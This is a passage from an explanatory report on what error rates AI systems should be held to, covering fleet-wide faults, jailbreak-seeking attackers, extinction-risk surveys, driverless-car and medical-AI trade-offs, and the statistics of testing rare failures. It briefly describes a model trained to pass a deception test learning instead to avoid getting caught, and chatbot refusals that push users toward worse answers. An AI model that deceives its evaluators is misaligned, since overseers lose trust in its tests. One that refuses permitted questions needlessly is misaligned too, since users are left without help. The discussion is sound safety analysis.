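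The company could reduce the harm without making the software more reliable. If it sent each update to 1% of its cars first, a fault that appeared immediately might kill 10 people instead of 1,000. With a 1% chance of such a fault each year, the expected toll would be 0.1 deaths a year, and the fleet would again save lives overall. Staged updates would not help with a fault that stayed dormant until, for example, the first severe ice storm after every car had the update. The case for a near-zero limit on shared faults depends almost entirely on dormant faults like this.

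### The worst failures may not have happened yet

A low observed failure rate can understate the danger because it leaves out kinds of failure too rare to have appeared yet. *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, an essay on an online forum, concludes that a safety technique must handle every possible failure mode, including those nobody has named. It says a perfect track record is necessary but not enough.

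Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a mathematical version of the argument. Suppose a report calculates that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's reasoning is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

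In their example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives a one in a million chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument. That is about a thousand times the reported risk, so nearly all of the real risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low, since one statistical model estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers deserve retraction.

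Experts have made such mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model omitted a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A safety argument for an American particle collider also contained a flaw that went unnoticed for five years while the machine ran, although correcting it lowered the estimated risk.

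Hidden failures, such as the flat spare tyre described earlier, also stay out of the record. Joe Rogero, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, contrasts them with evident failures in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He adds the example of a refinery valve stuck open. Nobody knows until a furnace malfunctions and someone tries to shut off its fuel, and what would have been an expensive shutdown becomes a deadly fire. He worries that AI developers may turn evident failures into hidden ones. Developers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them in a simulated setting, and they learn something important if it does. But if they then train the model to pass that test, it may learn either to stop deceiving them or to avoid getting caught, and the measured failure rate falls in both cases.

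One difficulty with this argument is that unknown dangers could count against any activity. Ord and his co-authors consider whether their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for it to happen, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works for some uses of AI. A hospital that rejects a diagnostic program still relies on doctors, who also make errors that nobody has recorded, so there are unknown risks on both sides. The reply doesn't work for a system that could plausibly cause a mass disaster when the existing method could not.

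The formula also creates a problem for supporters of near-zero limits. If a developer calculates that its model will fail once in a billion uses, the chance of a mistake in that calculation is probably much greater than one in a billion, so a single argument can hardly ever justify such a claim. Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments, so that a disaster requires all of them to be wrong. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

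### Attackers search for the input that fails

An average failure rate is a useful guide if the inputs a system receives in use resemble those it was tested on. But attackers look for inputs that make the system fail, and they can reuse and share any they find. A system with a low average failure rate may therefore fail every time for an attacker, which suggests that developers should leave almost no failures to find. Bloomfield and Rushby cite guidance with the slogan "if it's not secure it's not safe" from Britain's National Protective Security Authority.

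If one request in a million gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, most users will never see it happen. But an attacker who sends 10,000 random requests a day will need about 100 days on average to find one that works, and can then repeat it. At one failure in a billion, the same search would take about 270 years. Real attackers are much faster because they don't guess at random. According to Byrnes, despite years of work, nobody has yet made a language model that users cannot jailbreak (trick into breaking its rules).

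This argument is a poor reason for choosing a lower average error rate, because it shows that the average is the wrong thing to limit. If attackers can easily find an input that works, it hardly matters whether such inputs are one in a million or one in a billion. Engineers who protect critical systems instead define a "design basis threat", the most severe attack that a system has to withstand. A requirement for a chatbot might be that ten skilled people with a month and a fixed budget cannot get instructions for a biological weapon out of it. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that AI can face so many kinds of event that listing enough of them may be difficult.

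The strictness of the requirement should also depend on what a successful attack achieves. A user who tricks a chatbot into insulting him harms nobody else, so the developer can reasonably tolerate many such failures.

### Society may depend on AI more than on any earlier technology

*AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that a failure does more damage the longer a technology has worked, because people come to depend on useful technologies and find it hard to go back. Its examples are banks, Dutch dams and the Irish potato crop before the blight. The essay predicts that AI will have a part in medicine, electricity supply, news, military protection and the development of further AI, with many systems relying on one another's output. It concludes that if people will depend on AI more than on any earlier technology, AI should be more reliable than any of them has been.

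The essay's own example of AI systems relying on one another weakens this conclusion, because people can use such systems heavily without depending on every answer being right. In the example, a chatbot queries a search engine, which returns a page that someone wrote with the help of a second model. That model had summarised a report on software that a third model helped to write. According to the essay, chains like this fail all the time, yet people still find them useful. One commenter makes the same point about search engines, which are very unreliable but valuable because users can ignore bad results.

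The potato example also suggests a different remedy, which is to prepare a fallback. Millions of people in Ireland had nothing else to eat when the crop failed, and a second staple would have helped them more than a slightly hardier potato. Another commenter describes the core catcher, a specially shaped floor under some nuclear reactors that separates molten fuel into masses too small to sustain a chain reaction. Its designers assume that every other defence has already failed. A hospital could similarly keep staff who can work without its AI system and have them practise doing so regularly.

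Such a backup is expensive, and managers will be tempted to drop it after several years without a serious failure. If they do, or if nobody can do the work without AI any more, the argument for very high reliability becomes much stronger, but only for services that have lost their alternatives.

### Extinction on a risk matrix

Rogero's essay, which MIRI published in December 2025 as his own view, applies a refinery's risk matrix to AI research. He writes that oil and gas companies routinely accept, from a single source, at most very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. For accidents that could kill hundreds or thousands, they extend the matrix and add several layers of protection. Rogero extends it again to include human extinction, which he gives a probability of 5–10%. He argues that a mature industry that took such a risk seriously would halt operations immediately.

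He contrasts AI companies with Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Some scientists had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton reportedly decided not to go on if the chance was above three in a million, which is about 17,000 times lower than 5%. NASA accepts a much higher risk of losing a crew, 1 in 270, but astronauts know the danger and volunteer.

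The precise figure makes the story about Compton seem more reliable than it is. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces it to a 1959 magazine feature in which the novelist Pearl Buck recalled a conversation with him. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* retells it with odds of one in three million, a ninth of the original figure. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, denied that there was ever any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". A 1946 report by project scientists had shown that heated air would always lose more energy as radiation than the nuclear reactions in it could supply.

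Compton's limit is therefore one man's reported tolerance, not an established safety standard. It also isn't especially strict, since a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 24,000 expected deaths in today's population. The more useful part of the comparison is that the physicists understood the relevant laws well enough to settle the question by calculation before the test, while AI researchers have no equivalent calculation.

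Rogero's 5–10% comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Different groups of respondents answered three versions of the question. Each asked about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the figure covers more than the extinction for which Rogero uses it:

| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
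|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the group that considered only loss of control gave a median probability twice as high. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took the survey, and Grace and colleagues say the participants have no known skill at forecasting. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. If AI researchers were as sensitive to how a question is asked, rewording it could move their answer from far above Compton's limit to below it, although Grace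 and colleagues think expertise may reduce the effect.

Other groups have given much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% range from the event's audience, but people who attend such an event are not a random sample. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported public alarm at estimates of 10%, 20% and more from leading AI researchers. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to any use of such numbers in government decisions, and notes that governments also don't worry much about alien invasions.

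Rogero acknowledges that his figure covers the whole field, not one project in one year, and that he has left out the benefits of AI. He argues that the risk would still be extreme if the true probability were a few orders of magnitude lower. This holds up to a point, because a thousandth of 5% is still about 17 times Compton's limit. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but it does little to establish any particular probability. It contains no calculation that rules out a risk as low as one in a billion.

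### How reliable people already are

Some supporters of strict limits argue that AI has to be extremely reliable just to match people. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Vance (2022) notes that American drivers have about one road death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion. She compares this with a well-tested text model that was 99.997% reliable, which is a failure rate about 300,000 times higher.

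Vance makes similar estimates for other activities, and the fractions are correct given her assumptions. Three of the percentages are not:

| Activity | Failure rate | Percentage she gives | Correct percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, per decision | 1 in 10 billion | 99.999999999% | 99.99999999% |
| Flying an airliner, per chance to crash | 1 in 1 billion | 99.99999999% | 99.9999999% |
| Military shooting, per round | 1 in 100 million | 99.9999999% | 99.999999% |
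| Civilian shooting, per round | 1 in 20 million | 99.999995% | 99.999995% |
| Cosmetic surgery, per chance to kill | 1 in 60 million | 99.999998% | 99.999998% |

Each wrong entry has one nine too many, which makes people look ten times as reliable as Vance's own figures imply. She calls the numbers rough estimates, and an error of this size does not affect her main point.

A bigger problem is that she assumes 100 decisions per mile without giving evidence. With one decision per mile the failure rate would be 1 in 100 million, and with 1,000 it would be 1 in 100 billion, for the same drivers and deaths. She also compares deaths from driving with ordinary errors by the text model. Several commenters point out that drivers make many mistakes but correct most of them, and that roads and cars protect people from many of the rest. Drivers could get one decision in 100 wrong, or one per mile, and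 still have the same death rate if about one such mistake in 100 million were fatal. The death rate therefore does not show that drivers are right 99.99999999% of the time.

The death rate for human drivers, one per 100 million miles, is a demanding standard for driverless cars, however one counts driving decisions. But it is a human benchmark, not a near-zero threshold, and a system that matches people can be very reliable and still fail many times. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so this rate means about 30,000 deaths annually.

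### Which uses justify a near-zero threshold

The arguments support a near-zero threshold when a failure could kill very many people or permanently damage society, and nothing outside the AI system would reliably prevent that harm. Examples include an AI system that could launch nuclear weapons, one that could shut down a national power grid for months, and an advanced model that could escape human control. In these cases a long record of good performance is weak evidence of safety, and there may be no chance to learn from the first serious failure. The threshold should apply only to catastrophic failures, since such a system can make many harmless errors without coming closer to disaster.

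A learned system would need outside protection to meet such a threshold, as the previous section concluded. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that meeting a limit of one failure in a billion demands requires nearly complete understanding of how a system works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They too recommend simple independent monitors, which they call "guards". If nobody can build an adequate guard for one of these uses, the threshold in practice rules it out.

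Large car fleets and programs shared by many hospitals are intermediate cases. There is a good argument for a very strict limit on faults that could affect every copy at once, especially dormant faults that staged updates would miss. The argument for near-zero rates of ordinary crashes or missed diagnoses is much weaker, because people make those errors too and rejecting a better system also leads to deaths, as discussed in the next section.

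The arguments for a near-zero threshold have little force for translation, web search, drafting and most customer service, because users can usually check or undo the result and an attacker gains little by causing an error. The same model may need a much stricter limit in another use. For example, a mistranslated drug dose can kill a patient if nobody checks it.

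## Arguments for accepting more error

When a hospital or regulator rejects an AI system, people keep doing the work and making their own mistakes. Supporters of looser limits on AI error want those mistakes counted too. Their arguments are persuasive when a system's failures are ordinary and have already shown up in testing, but weaker when its worst failures may still be undiscovered.

### The cost of delay

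More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. The best-known estimate of what it would cost to wait for nearly perfect driverless cars is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND. They modelled road deaths with and without driverless cars in 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), a summary for general readers, compares two of them:

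| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars first on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later safety | About 90% better by 2035 | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting to introduce autonomous vehicles led to about 520,000 more deaths, even though buyers adopted the later cars faster. Early introduction saved more lives in the short run in most of the 500 futures, and in the long run in all of them. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, waiting until the cars were 75% better than human drivers also saved fewer lives in the long run than introducing them at 10% better, under every combination of conditions.

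In a smaller made-up case, most of the gain from using imperfect driverless cars early comes from faster learning. Suppose driverless cars take over a fifth of American driving, in which about 7,400 people a year would otherwise die. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 740 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 6,660. If the 90% cars are ten years away, using the 10% cars until then saves 7,400 lives. If experience on the road also brings the 90% cars three years sooner, the total over those ten years rises to about 25,000.

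RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggested that even driverless cars that are slightly worse drivers than people might save lives overall. In its hypothetical case, cars that were 10% worse would cause 740 extra deaths a year for seven years, but three extra years of improved cars would save nearly 20,000 lives. The people killed in the first seven years would have died partly for the benefit of later travellers, and many would never have agreed to take part.

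The learning effect is an assumption, though a reasonable one. RAND argued that the software improves as it is driven on more roads and in more kinds of weather, and that developers in 2017 had only small fleets with safety drivers. But Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that the model does not predict how fast safety will improve or how fast people will adopt the cars. The user supplies both, along with the growth in travel, the safety of ordinary cars and a few other values. None of the listed inputs specifically represents a public backlash or a fault shared by the whole fleet. The finding that early introduction is always better in the long run therefore applies to the scenarios the researchers chose to examine.

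The early scenario is out of date as a forecast, because nobody could buy such a car in 2020. Driverless cars instead reached the public mainly as company-run taxis in a limited number of cities. Developers have gained experience from those taxis without selling cars to consumers, and they can also learn from simulation and from cars with safety drivers. The more they can learn in these ways, the less they gain from a permissive limit.

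Kalra thought the right threshold for putting self-driving cars on sale was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. Kalra, whose husband ran a robotics start-up at the time, warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. In the made-up case without faster learning, a backlash that delayed the 90% cars by a little over 13 months would cancel out the lives saved over ten years.

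Undiscovered failures are a particular problem for a car estimated to be only 10% safer than human drivers, because the margin is so small. If its true death rate is 12% higher than the estimate, it is worse than a human driver. A car estimated to be 90% safer would be as dangerous as a human driver only if its true rate were ten times the estimate. A rare fault shared by every car, as in the previous section's fleet example, could easily use up the smaller margin. The case for early deployment therefore assumes that the failures already seen account for nearly all the harm.

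In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman accepts part of the case. He thinks that driverless cars that crash no more often than human drivers should not be held back just to wait for a lower crash rate. But he treats the crash rate as one requirement among several. He imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He expects the public would reject such cars, and with good reason, because far fewer children die that way now. He also notes that one bad software update can undo a good safety record, and that cheap driverless travel may increase how far people travel. If the cars were 10% safer per mile but people travelled 15% more, deaths would rise by 3.5%.

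Supporters of accepting more error can argue that developers will correct a dangerous pattern once it appears. After Waymo's driverless taxis passed stopped school buses, Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* argued that the important questions were how often this happened, how quickly the company fixed it and how human drivers compared. These questions are sensible, but officials in Austin reported more incidents after a software update, so developers cannot always fix even a known failure on the first attempt.

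### Is it a double standard?

People often accept a decision from a doctor or a judge without knowing how it was made, yet demand a full explanation from software. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that this standard for software is unrealistically high. People are frequently wrong about their own motives and make up reasons for their decisions afterwards. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then look for precedents to support it. Zerilli and colleagues would ask AI systems for the kind of explanation people give, such as which factors influenced a decision. They object to a House of Lords committee's recommendation that could delay some systems with a substantial effect on people's lives until developers can fully explain the systems' decisions.

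The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for machines because engineers can inspect and change a program's design far more easily than anyone can change a brain, and so are more responsible for how it behaves. Knowing that the Boeing 737 MAX software relied on a single sensor is much more useful than saying it "believed" the nose was too high, because engineers can fix the design. Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that every network has anything resembling a reason, since an image classifier may depend on an arithmetic combination of pixel values that matches no human concept. They allow exceptions where the demand for transparency would keep a valuable system out of use.

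This debate is mainly about transparency, which is a separate question from how many errors to allow. A hospital could require full explanations and still tolerate many mistakes. The two questions are connected, though, because an opaque system may fail in ways nobody can foresee. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that human thinking is opaque in a stable way that varies little between people. AI systems are built from different data for different goals, and they change quickly, so their hidden processes may lead to decisions that no person would make.

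The ordinary driving test depends on the uniformity Hill describes. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, perhaps in good weather, but can reasonably expect the learner to recognise a fire engine in the rain because of long experience with other people. A driverless car that performed equally well in the same test would give much weaker grounds for that expectation, so its developer would have to test it in the rain. It is therefore consistent to tolerate the same error rate from people and machines while requiring much more evidence about the machines. Anyone who wants to drop that requirement has to assume that the machine's undiscovered failures are roughly as familiar and as harmless as a person's.

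### Trading accuracy for speed or cost

*Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) concludes that a hospital may sometimes be right to use an AI system that is less accurate than the best clinicians reasonably available, because the system is faster or cheaper.

Their main example is sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection in which, they report, each hour of delay raises the risk of death by roughly 8%. They compare clinicians who diagnose 100 patients with software that diagnoses them earlier but makes twice as many errors. Their description is slightly inconsistent, because it gives all 100 patients sepsis and yet includes false alarms. The figures work if only some of the patients have it and everyone whose sepsis goes undetected dies:

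| | Clinicians, later | Software, earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| False alarms | 5 | 10 |
| Missed cases, all fatal | 5 | 10 |
| Deaths despite a correct diagnosis, because treatment came too late | 10 | 0 |
| Total deaths | 15 | 10 |

The example shows that a lower accuracy score can go with fewer deaths, provided false alarms do little harm. Mainz and colleagues say that antibiotics and intravenous fluids are very safe for individual patients, but this overstates their safety, since extra fluid can be dangerous for someone with heart failure. They also deliberately consider software that decides alone. A hospital could instead use the early warnings and have clinicians keep looking for cases the software missed, which might save more patients than either method by itself.

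One argument for accepting more error is that a cheaper system frees money for other patients. Mainz and colleagues cite a study that projected yearly savings of about $15 million by 2050 from automated diabetic screening in Singapore, with no loss of accuracy. They accept that it matters how the money is spent. A utilitarian might approve of a hospital using a slightly worse test for stomach cancer and spending the savings on better treatment for broken ankles, as long as total welfare rose. Many other philosophers would object to imposing a risk of death on a few people for a small benefit to many. The argument is easier to accept when the hospital saves money on mild conditions and spends it on serious ones.

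Both trades require the hospital to know the system's errors well enough to compare them with the benefits. In the sepsis example, the software saves five more lives than the clinicians. If a change in the hospital's record-keeping made the software miss six more cases, the clinicians would do better, and the hospital might not notice for some time.

### Drugs that nobody can explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. The philosopher Alex John London argued from these examples in 2019 that medicine should not reject an accurate AI system merely because nobody can explain it. In his view, such a system should be judged by carefully testing whether it works.

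London argues that medical explanations are often less reliable than trial results. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because a theory of cancer implied this would prevent recurrence, until a series of trials showed the theory was false. One trial of high-dose vitamin supplements in people at high risk of lung cancer stopped early because those who took them had more cancer and more deaths. A hospital that insists on an explanation could therefore choose a plausible but less accurate method. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy.

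He accepts not knowing how a system works, but he demands good evidence of how often it is right. He wants hospitals to use a system only for the exact task on which researchers have tested it, after trials comparing it with standard care, and to keep auditing it afterwards.

One reply is that evidence about a drug accumulates because the drug stays the same. An aspirin tablet made this year contains the same molecule as one made decades ago. Evidence about an AI system loses value each time its developer retrains it. The human body is also a more stable setting than a hospital, where scanners, record systems and the mix of patients can all change within months. The American Council on Science and Health describes a test by the news outlet STAT and researchers at MIT in which sepsis algorithms performed worse over time. The researchers had to work from public descriptions because the commercial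 algorithms were secret.

The difference is one of degree, since bacteria also evolve resistance to antibiotics that have not changed. But not knowing how a system works can make its decline harder to predict. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, discuss a program that learns to recognise COVID-19 from early symptoms such as loss of smell. As the virus mutates, those symptoms become less common and the program gets worse. Nobody can predict this without knowing which symptoms the program uses. They add that experience has shown drug trials to work, and that this success does not follow from drugs being poorly understood. AI systems would therefore need their own record of trials whose results held up in later use.

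A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was correct because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which kept many of them alive. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed less care could have killed them. London replies that predicting deaths under existing care is a different task from deciding who needs care, and that nobody had tested the model on the second task. This is a fair defence of his rule, but it means an accuracy test on old records is not enough. The hospital would also have to measure what happened to patients once doctors acted on the predictions.

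Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard raise the related objection in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence* that better diagnosis helps patients only if clinicians act on it, and clinicians may ignore a program they cannot understand. Suppose one program finds 95 of 100 cancers but doctors act on only 60% of its correct alerts, so 57 patients benefit. If a clearer program finds 85 and doctors act on 80% of them, 68 patients benefit. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a preference for accurate black boxes may itself be a lethal prejudice. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

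Drug trials do not rule out unknown failures either. A trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of showing no case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000. Regulators accept this partly because they can collect reports of side effects after approval, and those reports remain relevant while the drug stays the same. The comparison with AI therefore works best for software that stays at the tested version and that a hospital uses under conditions similar to those of the test, with someone checking the results. It also holds only if any failure the trial missed harms patients slowly enough for doctors to notice and stop it.

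### The side effects of strict limits

A strict limit on one kind of error can increase another. In the earlier screening example, finding 99% of cases instead of 90% caught nine more cases but caused 1,485 more false alarms, or 165 for each extra case. If every false alarm leads to a procedure that seriously injures one patient in 1,000, the stricter setting causes about 1.5 serious injuries for those nine extra cases. That may be acceptable for cancer but not for a mild condition. Staff who see many false alarms in a row may also start to ignore real ones.

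A developer can also lower a system's error rate by having it refuse difficult requests. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about the safety of combining two medicines. It answers everyone and is wrong 2% of the time, which makes 200 wrong answers. The developer then restricts it to the 6,000 easiest questions, where it is wrong only 0.5% of the time, or 30 times. The other 4,000 people have to look elsewhere:

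| Where the 4,000 people go | Error rate there | Wrong answers among all 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist | 1% | 70 |
| The unrestricted chatbot, for comparison | 4.25% | 200 |
| An online forum | 10% | 430 |

The chatbot's error rate falls by three-quarters in every case, but the number of people with a wrong answer more than doubles if they turn to the forum. These error rates are invented, and the real effect of a refusal depends on what people do next, which a developer who measures only the chatbot's answers will not see. The case against refusing also assumes that the developer knows how badly the chatbot does on the difficult questions. If the chatbot has an undiscovered tendency to approve a fatal combination, refusing may be right even when more of the forum's answers are wrong, because most of the forum's errors may be minor.

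Caution can also move risk to bystanders. Koopman warns that driverless taxis may stop in a traffic lane to reduce their own risk and block an emergency vehicle, or block junctions during a power cut. A stationary car is unlikely to injure its passengers and may never appear in crash statistics, but a patient waiting for a blocked ambulance could die. A limit on crashes alone would encourage such stops, so a regulator would need to count the delays too.

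A limit on error that is too loose may also lead people to switch to something more dangerous. Koopman points out that driverless cars as safe as human-driven ones would still be more dangerous per passenger-mile than public transport. Approving driverless cars could save lives if their passengers would otherwise have driven, but lead to more deaths if they would have taken the train.

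## What testing can prove about rare failures

A developer can test whether an AI system meets an error limit by running it many times and counting the failures. This works well for a limit of one failure in a thousand uses. It is expensive for one in a million and usually impossible for one in a billion, even if the system never fails during the test.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out is the solution to

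(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a program reads 3,000 scans without a failure, a hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the program fails less than about once in 1,000 scans. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of scans.

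| Limit to demonstrate | Failure-free trials needed | Time needed if one trial is an hour of use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% confidence it becomes 0.7. A single failure during the test raises the 95% figure from 3 to 4.7. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses the same arithmetic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from one of the standard's annexes that requires 3 billion failure-free hours at the strictest level.

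Completing the required trials without a failure is also hard. A system that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of doing so. For a 95% chance, its failure rate must be nearly 60 times lower than the permitted rate.

### How many miles a driverless car would need

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to cars in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. The distances are much longer if the fleet has some failures, or if it has to prove that it is better than human drivers:

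| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

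Injuries and crashes are much easier to test than deaths because they happen far more often. Small improvements are the hardest to prove. If driverless cars had 5% fewer deaths than human drivers, proving it would take 215 billion miles of driving. Americans together drive that far in about 26 days, so driverless cars would have to be common before this evidence could exist. The human benchmark also changes during such a long test. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

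Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before sale. They recommended pilot studies and regulations designed from the start to change as evidence came in. Driverless fleets are now much larger than 100 cars, which shortens the time needed for testing but doesn't reduce the number of miles required.

### Why one in a billion is out of reach

The classic argument about much lower failure rates comes from two NASA researchers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, began in 1993 with a simple model. A program gives either a right or a wrong answer to each input, and the outside world supplies the inputs in an unpredictable order. If the program handles *K* inputs an hour and each has a probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is

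1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*Kpt*)

This is the exponential failure model, in which the failure rate stays constant at *Kp* per hour. Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours. Testers who run several units at once divide the expected wait for the first failure by the number of units:

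| Units on test | Expected time until one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. The requirement allows one-tenth of the hourly failure rate permitted for airliners. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets even the airliner limit, 10,000 units would have to run for about 34 years without any of them failing.

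Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten units. This constraint is weaker for an AI model that runs in a data centre. A developer with a million copies could collect 3 billion hours in about four months. But Daniels and Tudor doubt that many short runs are equivalent to one long one. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies from March to July would not reveal the fault.

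Testers can also save time when a system acts rarely but can be tested quickly. Under the same one-in-a-billion requirement, a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each needs an expected 1.3 years of testing instead of over a million. Butler and Finelli considered this optimistic because slow systems usually need longer for each input and every answer must be checked. Checking can take longer than running the tests. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test setup that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core with automatic checking and about a million a second without it.

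Ashmore is more optimistic than Butler and Finelli about small programs. He notes that 4.6 million successful tests can support a claim of at most one failure per million uses with 99% confidence, and that computers can easily run that many. Some programs have so few possible inputs that engineers can try them all. One that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags has 134 million combinations, which 32 cores could test in under four hours at Ashmore's speed. An image classifier has too many possible inputs to test this way, since even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

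### Fixing faults gives diminishing returns

Developers usually repair a fault when a test reveals it, so they might hope to predict the final failure rate from how the rate falls with each repair. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. As testers removed bugs from one program, its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 by the sixth entry in the record. A curve fitted to the results implied that each repair cut the probability to about a quarter of its previous value.

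If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement. But each bug is harder to find than the last, and at ten inputs a second the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the estimated wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend holds far beyond the data, an assumption nobody could check.

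Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe diminishing returns from testing and repairing a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so later repairs remove faults that cause fewer failures. In some large systems the paper cites, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

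A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity. The only purely statistical way to rule this out is another long run without failures. Retraining a neural network carries the same risk.

### Several versions do not fail independently

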